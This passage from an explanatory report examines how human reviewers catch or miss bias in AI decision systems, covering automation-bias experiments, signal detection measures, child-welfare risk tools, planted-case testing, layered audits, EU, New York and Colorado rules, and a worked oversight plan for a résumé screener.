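Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance for harsh grades by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for teachers' characteristics. The difference between the raw averages is smaller, at 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient grades, the label made no statistically significant difference, but that estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41 points, so the effect could be as large as the one for harsh grades. In a combined analysis, however, they found that the label's effect differed between harsh and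 lenient grades.

Who teachers thought had given the wrong grade mattered less than seeing a wrong grade at all. Teachers who could see that four of five answers were correct still ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average when they thought a colleague had given the 5, which is almost half of the original error. An employer that replaced its AI with human graders would still need someone to catch mistakes like these.

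Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh AI grades because harshness made the AI seem competent. They estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect. This explanation is shaky because teachers judged the grader after choosing a grade and may have been justifying their choice. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when the grade was harsh.

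Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) reports that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The paper itself presents this finding more cautiously because the uncertainty ranges for some of these groups overlap. This evidence doesn't justify choosing reviewers by age or technical confidence.

The experiment did not involve bias against a group, but a grading program that underrates English learners would make the same kind of harsh error, and teachers might correct only part of it. Real grading would also be harder, because nobody tells teachers which answers are correct. But each teacher graded a single invented exercise with no consequences for a student, and might take more care with a real one.

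To measure automation bias fully, researchers also need to know how people perform without any suggestion. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave advice that was systematically wrong for some samples. In their third experiment, people who were warned about the AI's errors still made more mistakes with its help than people who worked alone.

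The wording of a warning can also matter. In another of their experiments, people were less likely to follow the AI's mistakes when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time.

Reviewers can rely on an AI too much in some ways and too little in others. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people checking facts gave AI predictions too little weight but also put in less effort when the AI's predictions were confident. A biased system that makes confident predictions could therefore get less scrutiny, even from reviewers who don't particularly trust it.

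### Seeing unfairness and acting on it

A teacher who leaves a harsh grade in place may have missed the error, or may have noticed it but hesitated to overrule the AI. The grading experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it included no correct grades. A teacher who raised every grade would have seemed to catch the harsh ones without being able to spot errors.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to separate a reviewer's sensitivity from their threshold. Psychologists developed the theory to study how people detect faint sounds. It assumes that each decision gives the reviewer some evidence of unfairness, and that unfair decisions usually give more than fair ones, with some overlap. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell unfair decisions from fair ones, and the threshold is how much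 evidence that reviewer needs before overriding a decision.

Researchers calculate both from two rates. The hit rate is the share of unfair decisions that the reviewer overrides, and the false alarm rate is the share of fair decisions that the reviewer overrides by mistake:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84, z(20%) is −0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. A sensitivity of 0 means the reviewer can't tell fair decisions from unfair ones. A higher threshold means the reviewer needs more evidence.

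Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are unfair, and two reviewers check all of them:

| | Eager reviewer | Cautious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 5% |
| Unfair decisions caught, out of 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Fair decisions wrongly changed, out of 950 | 190 | About 48 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 17% | 34% |
| Share of final decisions that were right | 80% | 93% |
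| Sensitivity | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0.82 |

The two reviewers are almost equally good at recognising unfairness, but the eager one catches 15 more unfair decisions because the cautious one needs more evidence before acting. If told to be more suspicious, the cautious reviewer would catch more unfair decisions but also wrongly change more fair ones.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge either reviewer. Someone who approved every decision would be right 95% of the time, more often than either reviewer, but would catch none of the 50 unfair decisions. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar point about studies of AI assistance. These studies often report accuracy and agreement with the AI, but neither measure shows whether the assistance changed how much evidence people require.

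The better threshold depends on the harm each mistake does. Compared with the cautious reviewer, the eager one prevents 15 misses at the cost of about 142 extra false alarms. The eager reviewer is therefore preferable only if missing an unfair decision does more than about 9.5 times as much harm as wrongly changing a fair one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a general rule for the best threshold. Put simply, a reviewer should override when the evidence is more likely to come from an unfair decision than from a fair one by at least this factor:

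(fair decisions / unfair decisions) × (harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss)

Here there are 19 fair decisions for every unfair one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the reviewer should act only on evidence that is at least 19 times as likely to appear when a decision is unfair as when it is fair. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the factor falls to 1, which matches the eager reviewer's threshold.

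Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, used this approach to study how people recognise gender discrimination. Under a company's rule, employees deserved a pay rise if the average of their three scores was above 3.5. Participants first learned this rule by predicting decisions from employees' scores until they got 18 out of 20 right. They then saw 256 decisions with names and portraits, and flagged those they suspected of bias. In the first study, 64 of the decisions broke the rule, half by denying women a rise they deserved and half by giving men one they didn't.

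In the first three of five studies, participants flagged denied rises more readily than granted ones, mostly because they had a lower threshold for flagging denials. Their sensitivity differed only slightly. Their threshold was also lower for decisions that matched a familiar pattern, such as a woman losing out. A reviewer with these tendencies would probably catch more unfair rejections of women than of men, but would also wrongly flag more fair rejections of women.

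Jakob and colleagues point out that teaching people to recognise signs of discrimination makes sense if their sensitivity is low. If the problem is their threshold, they may instead need accurate information about how common discrimination is. The study's participants were all White and judged invented cases involving only White employees, so these effects could be larger or smaller in a real workplace.

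### Where reviewers reduced a system's disparity

Child-welfare agencies in the US receive many reports of possible abuse or neglect, and staff must decide quickly which families to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff see a risk score from a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone:

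| Share of reported children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

When workers used the tool, their gap was 10.8 points smaller than the tool's. But their decisions were almost the same as before the tool arrived. They might have recognised its mistakes or mostly ignored it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research in which the county's call screeners had little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable.

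A smaller gap also does not prove that the workers' decisions were better. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it. With corrected data from the county, the tool alone was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say whether the tool alone or the workers using it did better. Accuracy is also hard to measure here because an investigation can affect the later outcomes that the tool tries to predict.

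A fault in the tool provides better evidence that workers could recognise wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when the tool miscalculated some of the information about families' past contact with the agency. Workers could still look up the correct records. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they used these records and their experience to decide to investigate some families with low scores. They were free to do so, although the county's guidelines strongly encouraged them to investigate the families with the highest scores.

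A randomised trial elsewhere found that workers and a similar tool can improve on each other. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) let child-protection teams consult a risk score for a randomly selected group of reported families. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would later place the child in foster care. In a sample of 4,681, children whose cases came with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The teams also did not increase investigations of children with high scores, so they weren't simply following the tool.

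Grimon and Mills could not legally test the tool alone, but they estimate that it would have done worse than the teams, both in protecting children and in treating groups equally. In their calculations, the workers prevented excessive investigation of Hispanic and low-income children. The tool seems to have reduced the workers' investigations of low-risk Black children, although Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

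These workers differed from the participants in the résumé experiment. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not take into account. About five of them discussed each family together and wrote notes. The tool gave them a risk level rather than a recommendation, and they could disregard it. The résumé screeners worked alone for four minutes on candidates who gave them little reason to disagree with the AI.

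Extra information may be the most important difference. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists performed better when given information about the patient's situation, but on average did not improve when given an AI's predictions. Information is not always enough, though, since the Greek teachers could see exactly which answers were correct and still left much of the error uncorrected.

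Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects remain unclear. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams, but the agency did not assign workers to teams at random, so larger teams may have had more experienced members or different cases.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

An employer can find out what its reviewers catch by planting cases whose correct outcome it knows. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such tests with checklists. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer attended training on automation bias, which European law expects reviewers to be aware of, but it can't confirm that the reviewer catches anything. Tests cost more and need expertise, and an employer may have to repeat them when the system or the staff change.

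The employer first has to decide what counts as unfair, because definitions of fairness can conflict. In hiring, one workable definition is that the system is unfair when it rejects someone who clearly meets the job's written criteria. The employer can have several experienced people rate old applications with the names and the system's advice removed, and keep only the applications on which the raters agree. The employer then attaches a wrong recommendation to some of these applications and the right one to others.

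The correct recommendations matter as much as the wrong ones, because the employer needs them to calculate a false alarm rate. The cases should also include different groups, and errors that help people as well as errors that harm them. If every planted error were a woman wrongly rejected, a reviewer could catch them all by approving every woman. To avoid harming real applicants, the employer should use altered copies of old files and remove them before anyone acts on the result. It can tell staff to expect tests without saying which cases are tests.

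To test for automation bias, the employer can label the same decisions as an AI's for some reviewers and a colleague's for others, as Goulas and colleagues did. Suppose each group of reviewers judges 40 unfair and 40 fair decisions. The last two rows show two possible results for the AI label:

| Label | Unfair decisions overridden | Fair decisions overridden | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
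| A colleague's | 32 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 1.63 | 0 |
| An AI's: reviewers become reluctant | 20 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 1.55 | 0.77 |
| An AI's: reviewers see less | 20 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

In both results, reviewers catch 20 unfair decisions with the AI label, down from 32 without it. Reluctant reviewers still recognise unfairness but hesitate to overrule the AI, so the employer could tell them that it expects overrides and how often the system is wrong. Reviewers who notice less unfairness may be reading the files less carefully, and asking them to override more often would mainly produce more false alarms.

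These figures include a small correction from *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. A reviewer who catches every planted case has a hit rate of 100%, which would make the sensitivity infinite. To prevent this, the tester adds 0.5 to the number of overrides and 1 to the number of cases, so 32/40 becomes 32.5/41.

Small tests can't rank individual reviewers reliably. If someone catches 16 of 20 unfair cases, the true share they catch could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 80% of unfair cases from one who catches 50% takes about 36 unfair cases per reviewer, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. If 5% of cases are unfair, each reviewer would have to read about 720 cases to see that many, which would take about 36 working days at 20 cases a day.

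A test in which half the cases are unfair saves time, but people tend to flag unfairness more readily when they expect more of it. Such a test is therefore better for measuring reviewers' sensitivity than for measuring the threshold they use in their normal work. To measure the threshold, the employer can mix a few planted cases into ordinary work over several months and combine all reviewers' results.

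Planted errors also can't reveal the problem Wilson and colleagues found, because choosing either of two equally qualified candidates is not an error. The employer can instead show reviewers sets of equally qualified candidates and randomly vary which group the AI recommends. If reviewers choose women 50% of the time without advice, 70% when the AI recommends women and 30% when it recommends men, a biased system could sway their close decisions even if they catch every planted error.

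## Combining human review with system design

Reviewers can catch every error planted to test them and still miss a bias that shows up only across hundreds of cases. Finding such a bias requires other checks, and the right one depends on the bias's source.

### Matching checks to sources

| Source of the bias | Check most likely to reveal it | Why reading single cases is not enough |
|---|---|---|
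| Training data | An audit of the data for missing groups, faulty labels and poor proxies | A wrongly low score looks like a weak applicant |
| Training process | Repeated training runs with different seeds, and paired tests of the finished system | The reviewer never sees the same application under another name |
| Use of the system | Logs of decisions and outcomes over months | Each decision looks reasonable in light of earlier results |
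| Reviewers themselves | Planted cases and an audit of overrides | People may not notice their own preferences |
| Something nobody thought to test | Appeals, complaints and bounties | Reviewers look for the problems they already know about |

An employer that buys its screener usually can't inspect the training data or repeat the training, so it has to ask the vendor for those results. The employer can run paired tests itself. These reveal both inherited bias and bias developed in training, but they don't distinguish between the two.

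Appeals can reveal problems nobody anticipated. Suppose a screener misreads résumés laid out by a program for blind people and wrongly rejects 200 applicants. If 2% appeal, the employer gets four appeals. One person who reads all four might notice the shared layout, but four people who read one each probably wouldn't. The employer should keep all appeals and their causes in one log. A lack of appeals is weak evidence that the screener works well, because many applicants don't know that software screened them.

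A bias bounty pays outsiders to find biases. Twitter ran one in 2021 for the program that cropped images on its site. The winner altered artificial faces and found that the program favoured those that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. An employer could give outsiders a test copy of its screener and some invented applications. It should pay only for biases that reappear in fresh applications, since people who try thousands of combinations will find some gaps by chance.

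### Designing the review of individual cases

A reviewer who records a decision before seeing the AI's answer can't just copy it. The record also shows how often the AI changed the reviewer's mind, and in whose favour. But people can still defer to the AI afterwards. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, participants judged first and still switched about a third of the time when the AI disagreed. Judging first also saves no reading time, so an employer may want to limit it to borderline cases and a random sample of the rest.

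Hiding names, photographs and ages makes it harder for reviewers to act on their own preferences. The professionals in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues favoured women when they worked without advice, which would have been harder if they hadn't known who was a woman. But a college or a dialect can still reveal a person's group, and hiding names can backfire. In a French experiment published in 2015, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon gave some employers anonymous résumés, which made those employers less likely to interview minority applicants. The employers had volunteered, so they may have been unusually favourable to minority applicants they could identify.

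Auditors, unlike reviewers, need to see cues about which group a person belongs to. Healey, Byrum and colleagues (2025), in *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias*, assessed a language model's written answers to questions about two people. Scoring each answer on many scales took a lot of training, and raters often disagreed. Raters spotted bias more easily when they compared two answers side by side, with the people's roles swapped. In one pair, the model wrote that a grandfather did not value equal rights, but in the swapped version it wrote only that the grandson "appears" not to.

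Explanations can help reviewers if they list facts to check, such as a missing licence, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine reports that people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. An explanation may also leave out the bias. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, the models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

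Some evidence supports warning reviewers about errors. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had people choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants checked the information more thoroughly when told that the system could make errors, but not when the researchers stressed that participants were responsible for the decision. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and careful people may do both. A warning is not a complete remedy, because the warned participants in Vicente and Matute's experiment still made more mistakes with the AI than people who worked alone.

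Sending only uncertain cases to people saves time. Healey and colleagues used software to clear most pairs of answers because they were plainly equivalent, and people reviewed the rest. The raters also found faults in the test. In one question, idol worship counted as a stereotype about Hindus but not about Catholics, although one rater pointed out that people apply it to both.

Sending only uncertain cases to human reviewers can miss bias, because a biased system can be confident and wrong. Suppose a screener scores applicants from 0 to 1, rejects those below 0.4 and sends those between 0.4 and 0.6 to a reviewer. If it takes 0.2 points off everyone over 50, an older applicant who deserves 0.55 gets 0.35 and never reaches the reviewer. An auditor might notice that the older applicants who reach the reviewer are stronger than younger ones with the same scores. The employer should also send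 reviewers a random sample of the applicants the system rejects automatically.

Reviewers need enough time and authority to disagree with the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff had to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets were based on the number of notices, and many staff approved them without a proper review.

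These cases show how oversight can fail, but not how much extra time would have helped. Time may not be enough, since the Greek teachers only partly corrected errors they could plainly see. Authority may not be enough either. According to the EDPS, Gaudeul and colleagues also found that employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Managers therefore have to make clear that they want unfair decisions overridden, even when this slows hiring.

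Finally, the employer should audit the overrides, because reviewers can add a bias to a fair system. Suppose a screener recommends 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women with similar qualifications. Reviewers then rescue 60 of the 600 rejected men but only 30 of the 600 rejected women:

| | Men | Women | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections that reviewers overturn | 10% | 5% | About 0.1% |
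| Final selection rate | 46% | 43% | About 18% |

An auditor who looked only at the final selection rates could dismiss the gap as chance, but the overrides show that reviewers treated the two groups differently. The number of overrides is harder to interpret. A reviewer who changes almost nothing may have an accurate system or may not be reading the files, and planting cases with known errors can show which is true.

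### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a release test misses 30% of biases and reviewers miss 70%. It is tempting to multiply these figures and conclude that 21% go undetected, but this is right only if the reviewers' misses are independent of the test's. The general formula is:

share undetected = share the test misses × share of those that reviewers also miss

Of 100 biases, the test catches 70 and reviewers catch 30. The result depends on how far their catches overlap:

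| Of the 30 biases the test misses, reviewers catch | Biases left undetected |
|---|---|
| None, because the test has already caught everything they notice | 30 |
| 9, because their misses are independent of the test's | 21 |
| All 30, because they notice only what the test misses | 0 |

Reviewers and the test will probably catch many of the same biases if both look for the same familiar stereotypes. They overlap less if reviewers have information that the test lacks, as the child-welfare workers did when they looked up families' correct records. Adding a different kind of check may therefore help more than improving an existing one. For example, if reviewers notice only what the test has already caught, raising their catch rate from 30% to 50% catches no additional biases, but an outcome log that catches half of the 30 remaining biases leaves only 15.

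Adding reviewers can result in more undetected bias. The EDPS warns that organisations may test their systems less thoroughly if they expect people to catch the errors. For example, a developer's release test might miss 30% of biases. If the developer adds reviewers but relaxes the test so that it misses 50%, and the reviewers independently miss 70% of those, 35% of all biases go undetected.

An auditor can estimate what both checks missed from the overlap between them, as biologists do when they estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice. Suppose the test finds 14 biases and reviewers find 10, of which seven are the same. Reviewers found half of the test's biases (7 of 14), so if the two checks are independent, they probably found about half of all biases:

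estimated total = 14 × 10 / 7 = 20

Together, the checks found 17 different biases (14 + 10 − 7), which leaves about three undetected. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it is too low if some biases are easy for both checks to find and others are hard for both.

More layers of review also mean more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of fair systems, about 14% of fair systems will trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³). An alarm should therefore lead to a second test on new cases, and the employer can pause the system in the meantime if the possible harm is serious.

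### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the developers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. According to Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, developers must examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article emphasises feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

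Testing for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to extend an exception to more organisations. An employer may now process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain serious biases, and if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The employer must keep the data secure, not share it, and delete it after correcting the bias. The exception does not require employers to run these checks.

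The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

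None of these duties applies to hiring systems yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so an employer could keep using an older screener after 2027 without these checks. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

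Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Kupfer and colleagues argue that human oversight has to involve active assessment rather than passive approval. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

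New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must have an independent auditor test their automated hiring tools for bias every year, and must publish the results and tell candidates about the tools. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a large disparity and keep using the tool.

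In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found only one. The Comptroller's newsletter, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. It also reports that applicants often don't know employers are using these tools, which makes complaints a weak substitute for inspections.

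Colorado's AI law has moved from preventing discrimination towards notice and appeal. In May 2026, the governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the state's 2024 AI act before that act took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Ordinary discrimination law still applies.

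Colorado's new law covers decisions made from January 1, 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the law. Employers must tell applicants when an automated system will materially influence a decision. If the result is unfavourable, the employer has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

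The law also defines meaningful human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, and understand the system's limits and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must not "default to the system output". Employers must keep records for at least three years. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

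### Whether oversight duties protect people or shift blame

Critics worry that requiring human oversight lets organisations use a faulty system and blame the reviewer when it fails. In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car alerted its driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision, after driving itself for almost 20 minutes. The EDPS notes that investigators faulted both the driver, who had been watching a television show, and Uber, whose design did too little to keep her attentive. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

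The EDPS also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that companies automate a task because the machine does it better, and then ask a person to check the machine. She called this checking "an impossible task". Her argument is strongest for tasks that require fast reactions. A recruiter with ten minutes, the full application and written criteria is in a better position to check the system, and may have information that the system does not.

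Supporters of oversight duties can point to the child-welfare teams that improved on a risk score's decisions, and to appeals, which give rejected people a way to correct errors. The duties can also make it harder to blame reviewers. The AI Act requires employers to give reviewers authority and support. Colorado's law divides fault for discrimination between the developer and the organisation that used the system, and cancels contract terms that would protect either from liability for its own discriminatory acts.

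The disagreement is partly about whether the law should require the right conditions for oversight or proof that oversight works. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The Parliament Magazine piece proposes that developers should have to run randomised trials of oversight before release, and that nobody should deploy a system in its current form if people can't prevent its biases. Such trials would be expensive for small companies, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Planted cases are cheaper and test the employer's own reviewers.

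Neither the AI Act nor Colorado's law sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An employer could therefore meet a duty to appoint trained reviewers even if those reviewers caught very few errors. Oversight duties are more likely to protect people if the employer must measure what reviewers catch, and must fix or withdraw the system when they catch too little.

### A plan for a résumé screener

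Suppose a US employer receives 2,000 applications a month and buys a screener based on a language model. The screener recommends 600 applicants for interview, refers 200 borderline cases to reviewers and rejects 1,200. It keeps no memory from one application to the next, which removes one way for a bias to form in use. The employer could divide the checks as follows:

| Who | What they check | How often | Result that stops the system |
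|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor and the employer's analyst | What the system predicts, which groups are missing from the data, and how accurate the labels are for each group | Before launch and after retraining | The vendor cannot answer, or the labels are clearly less accurate for one group |
| A tester from outside the recruiting team | 10,000 paired applications for each comparison by race, gender or age, using the employer's own prompt and job postings | Before launch, every quarter and before each new version | The 95% interval for the gap extends beyond one percentage point in either direction |
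| Trained reviewers | All borderline cases and 100 randomly selected rejections a month, with names hidden and the reviewer's own decision first | Every working day | At least 10 of the 100 rejected applicants clearly met the written criteria |
| The analyst | Selection rates by group for each job, and override rates by group | Every month | A selection rate below 80% of the highest group's, with less than a 0.4% probability of so large a gap by chance |
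| The outside tester | Planted cases in the reviewers' ordinary work | Continuously, with results every quarter | Reviewers catch fewer than half of the unfair decisions |
| A manager who took no part in the original decision | Every appeal, with the causes in one log | Within 30 days of each appeal | Three successful appeals with the same cause |
| An independent auditor | All these records, and a bias bounty on a test copy | Every year | The employer ignored an earlier result that should have stopped the system |

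These limits are examples, and the employer should set its own before it sees any results. The rule for paired tests requires evidence that the gap is small. If it required only that the gap not be statistically significant, a biased screener could pass because the sample was too small. With 10,000 independent pairs, of which 6% get different answers, the 95% interval extends about half a percentage point either side of the measured gap, so the screener passes only if the measured gap is below about half a point.

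The limit for rejected applicants allows for some ordinary mistakes. A sample of 100 rejections will contain ten or more clearly wrong ones about 3% of the time if 5% of all rejections are clearly wrong, and about 94% of the time if 15% are.

The 0.4% limit is the usual 5% divided by 12, to correct for testing every month. An employer that makes more comparisons needs a lower limit. A gap that is statistically significant at the 5% level but not at the stricter one should lead to an investigation. An override gap should lead to an investigation of the reviewers, since stopping the screener would not fix it.

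At ten minutes each, the reviewers' 300 cases take 50 hours a month. An employer in the EU that relied on human decisions to comply with Article 22 would need a person to decide all 1,400 cases the screener did not recommend, which would take about 233 hours.

One named manager should have the authority to stop the system, and that manager's pay should not depend on how quickly the company hires. The employer also needs a plan for hiring without the screener. Reading all 2,000 applications would take about 333 hours a month, the work of roughly two full-time staff. Without such a plan, managers will be under pressure to explain away a bad result.

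After the employer stops the screener, staff should reread the applications rejected since the screener last passed a test, starting with those from the group the bias affected. If the screener fails a quarterly paired test, that could mean 3,600 applications and 600 hours of work. The employer should contact the people it wrongly rejected and consider them for any job that is still open. The employer should restart the screener only after the vendor has fixed the fault and the new version has passed the paired tests on fresh applications.
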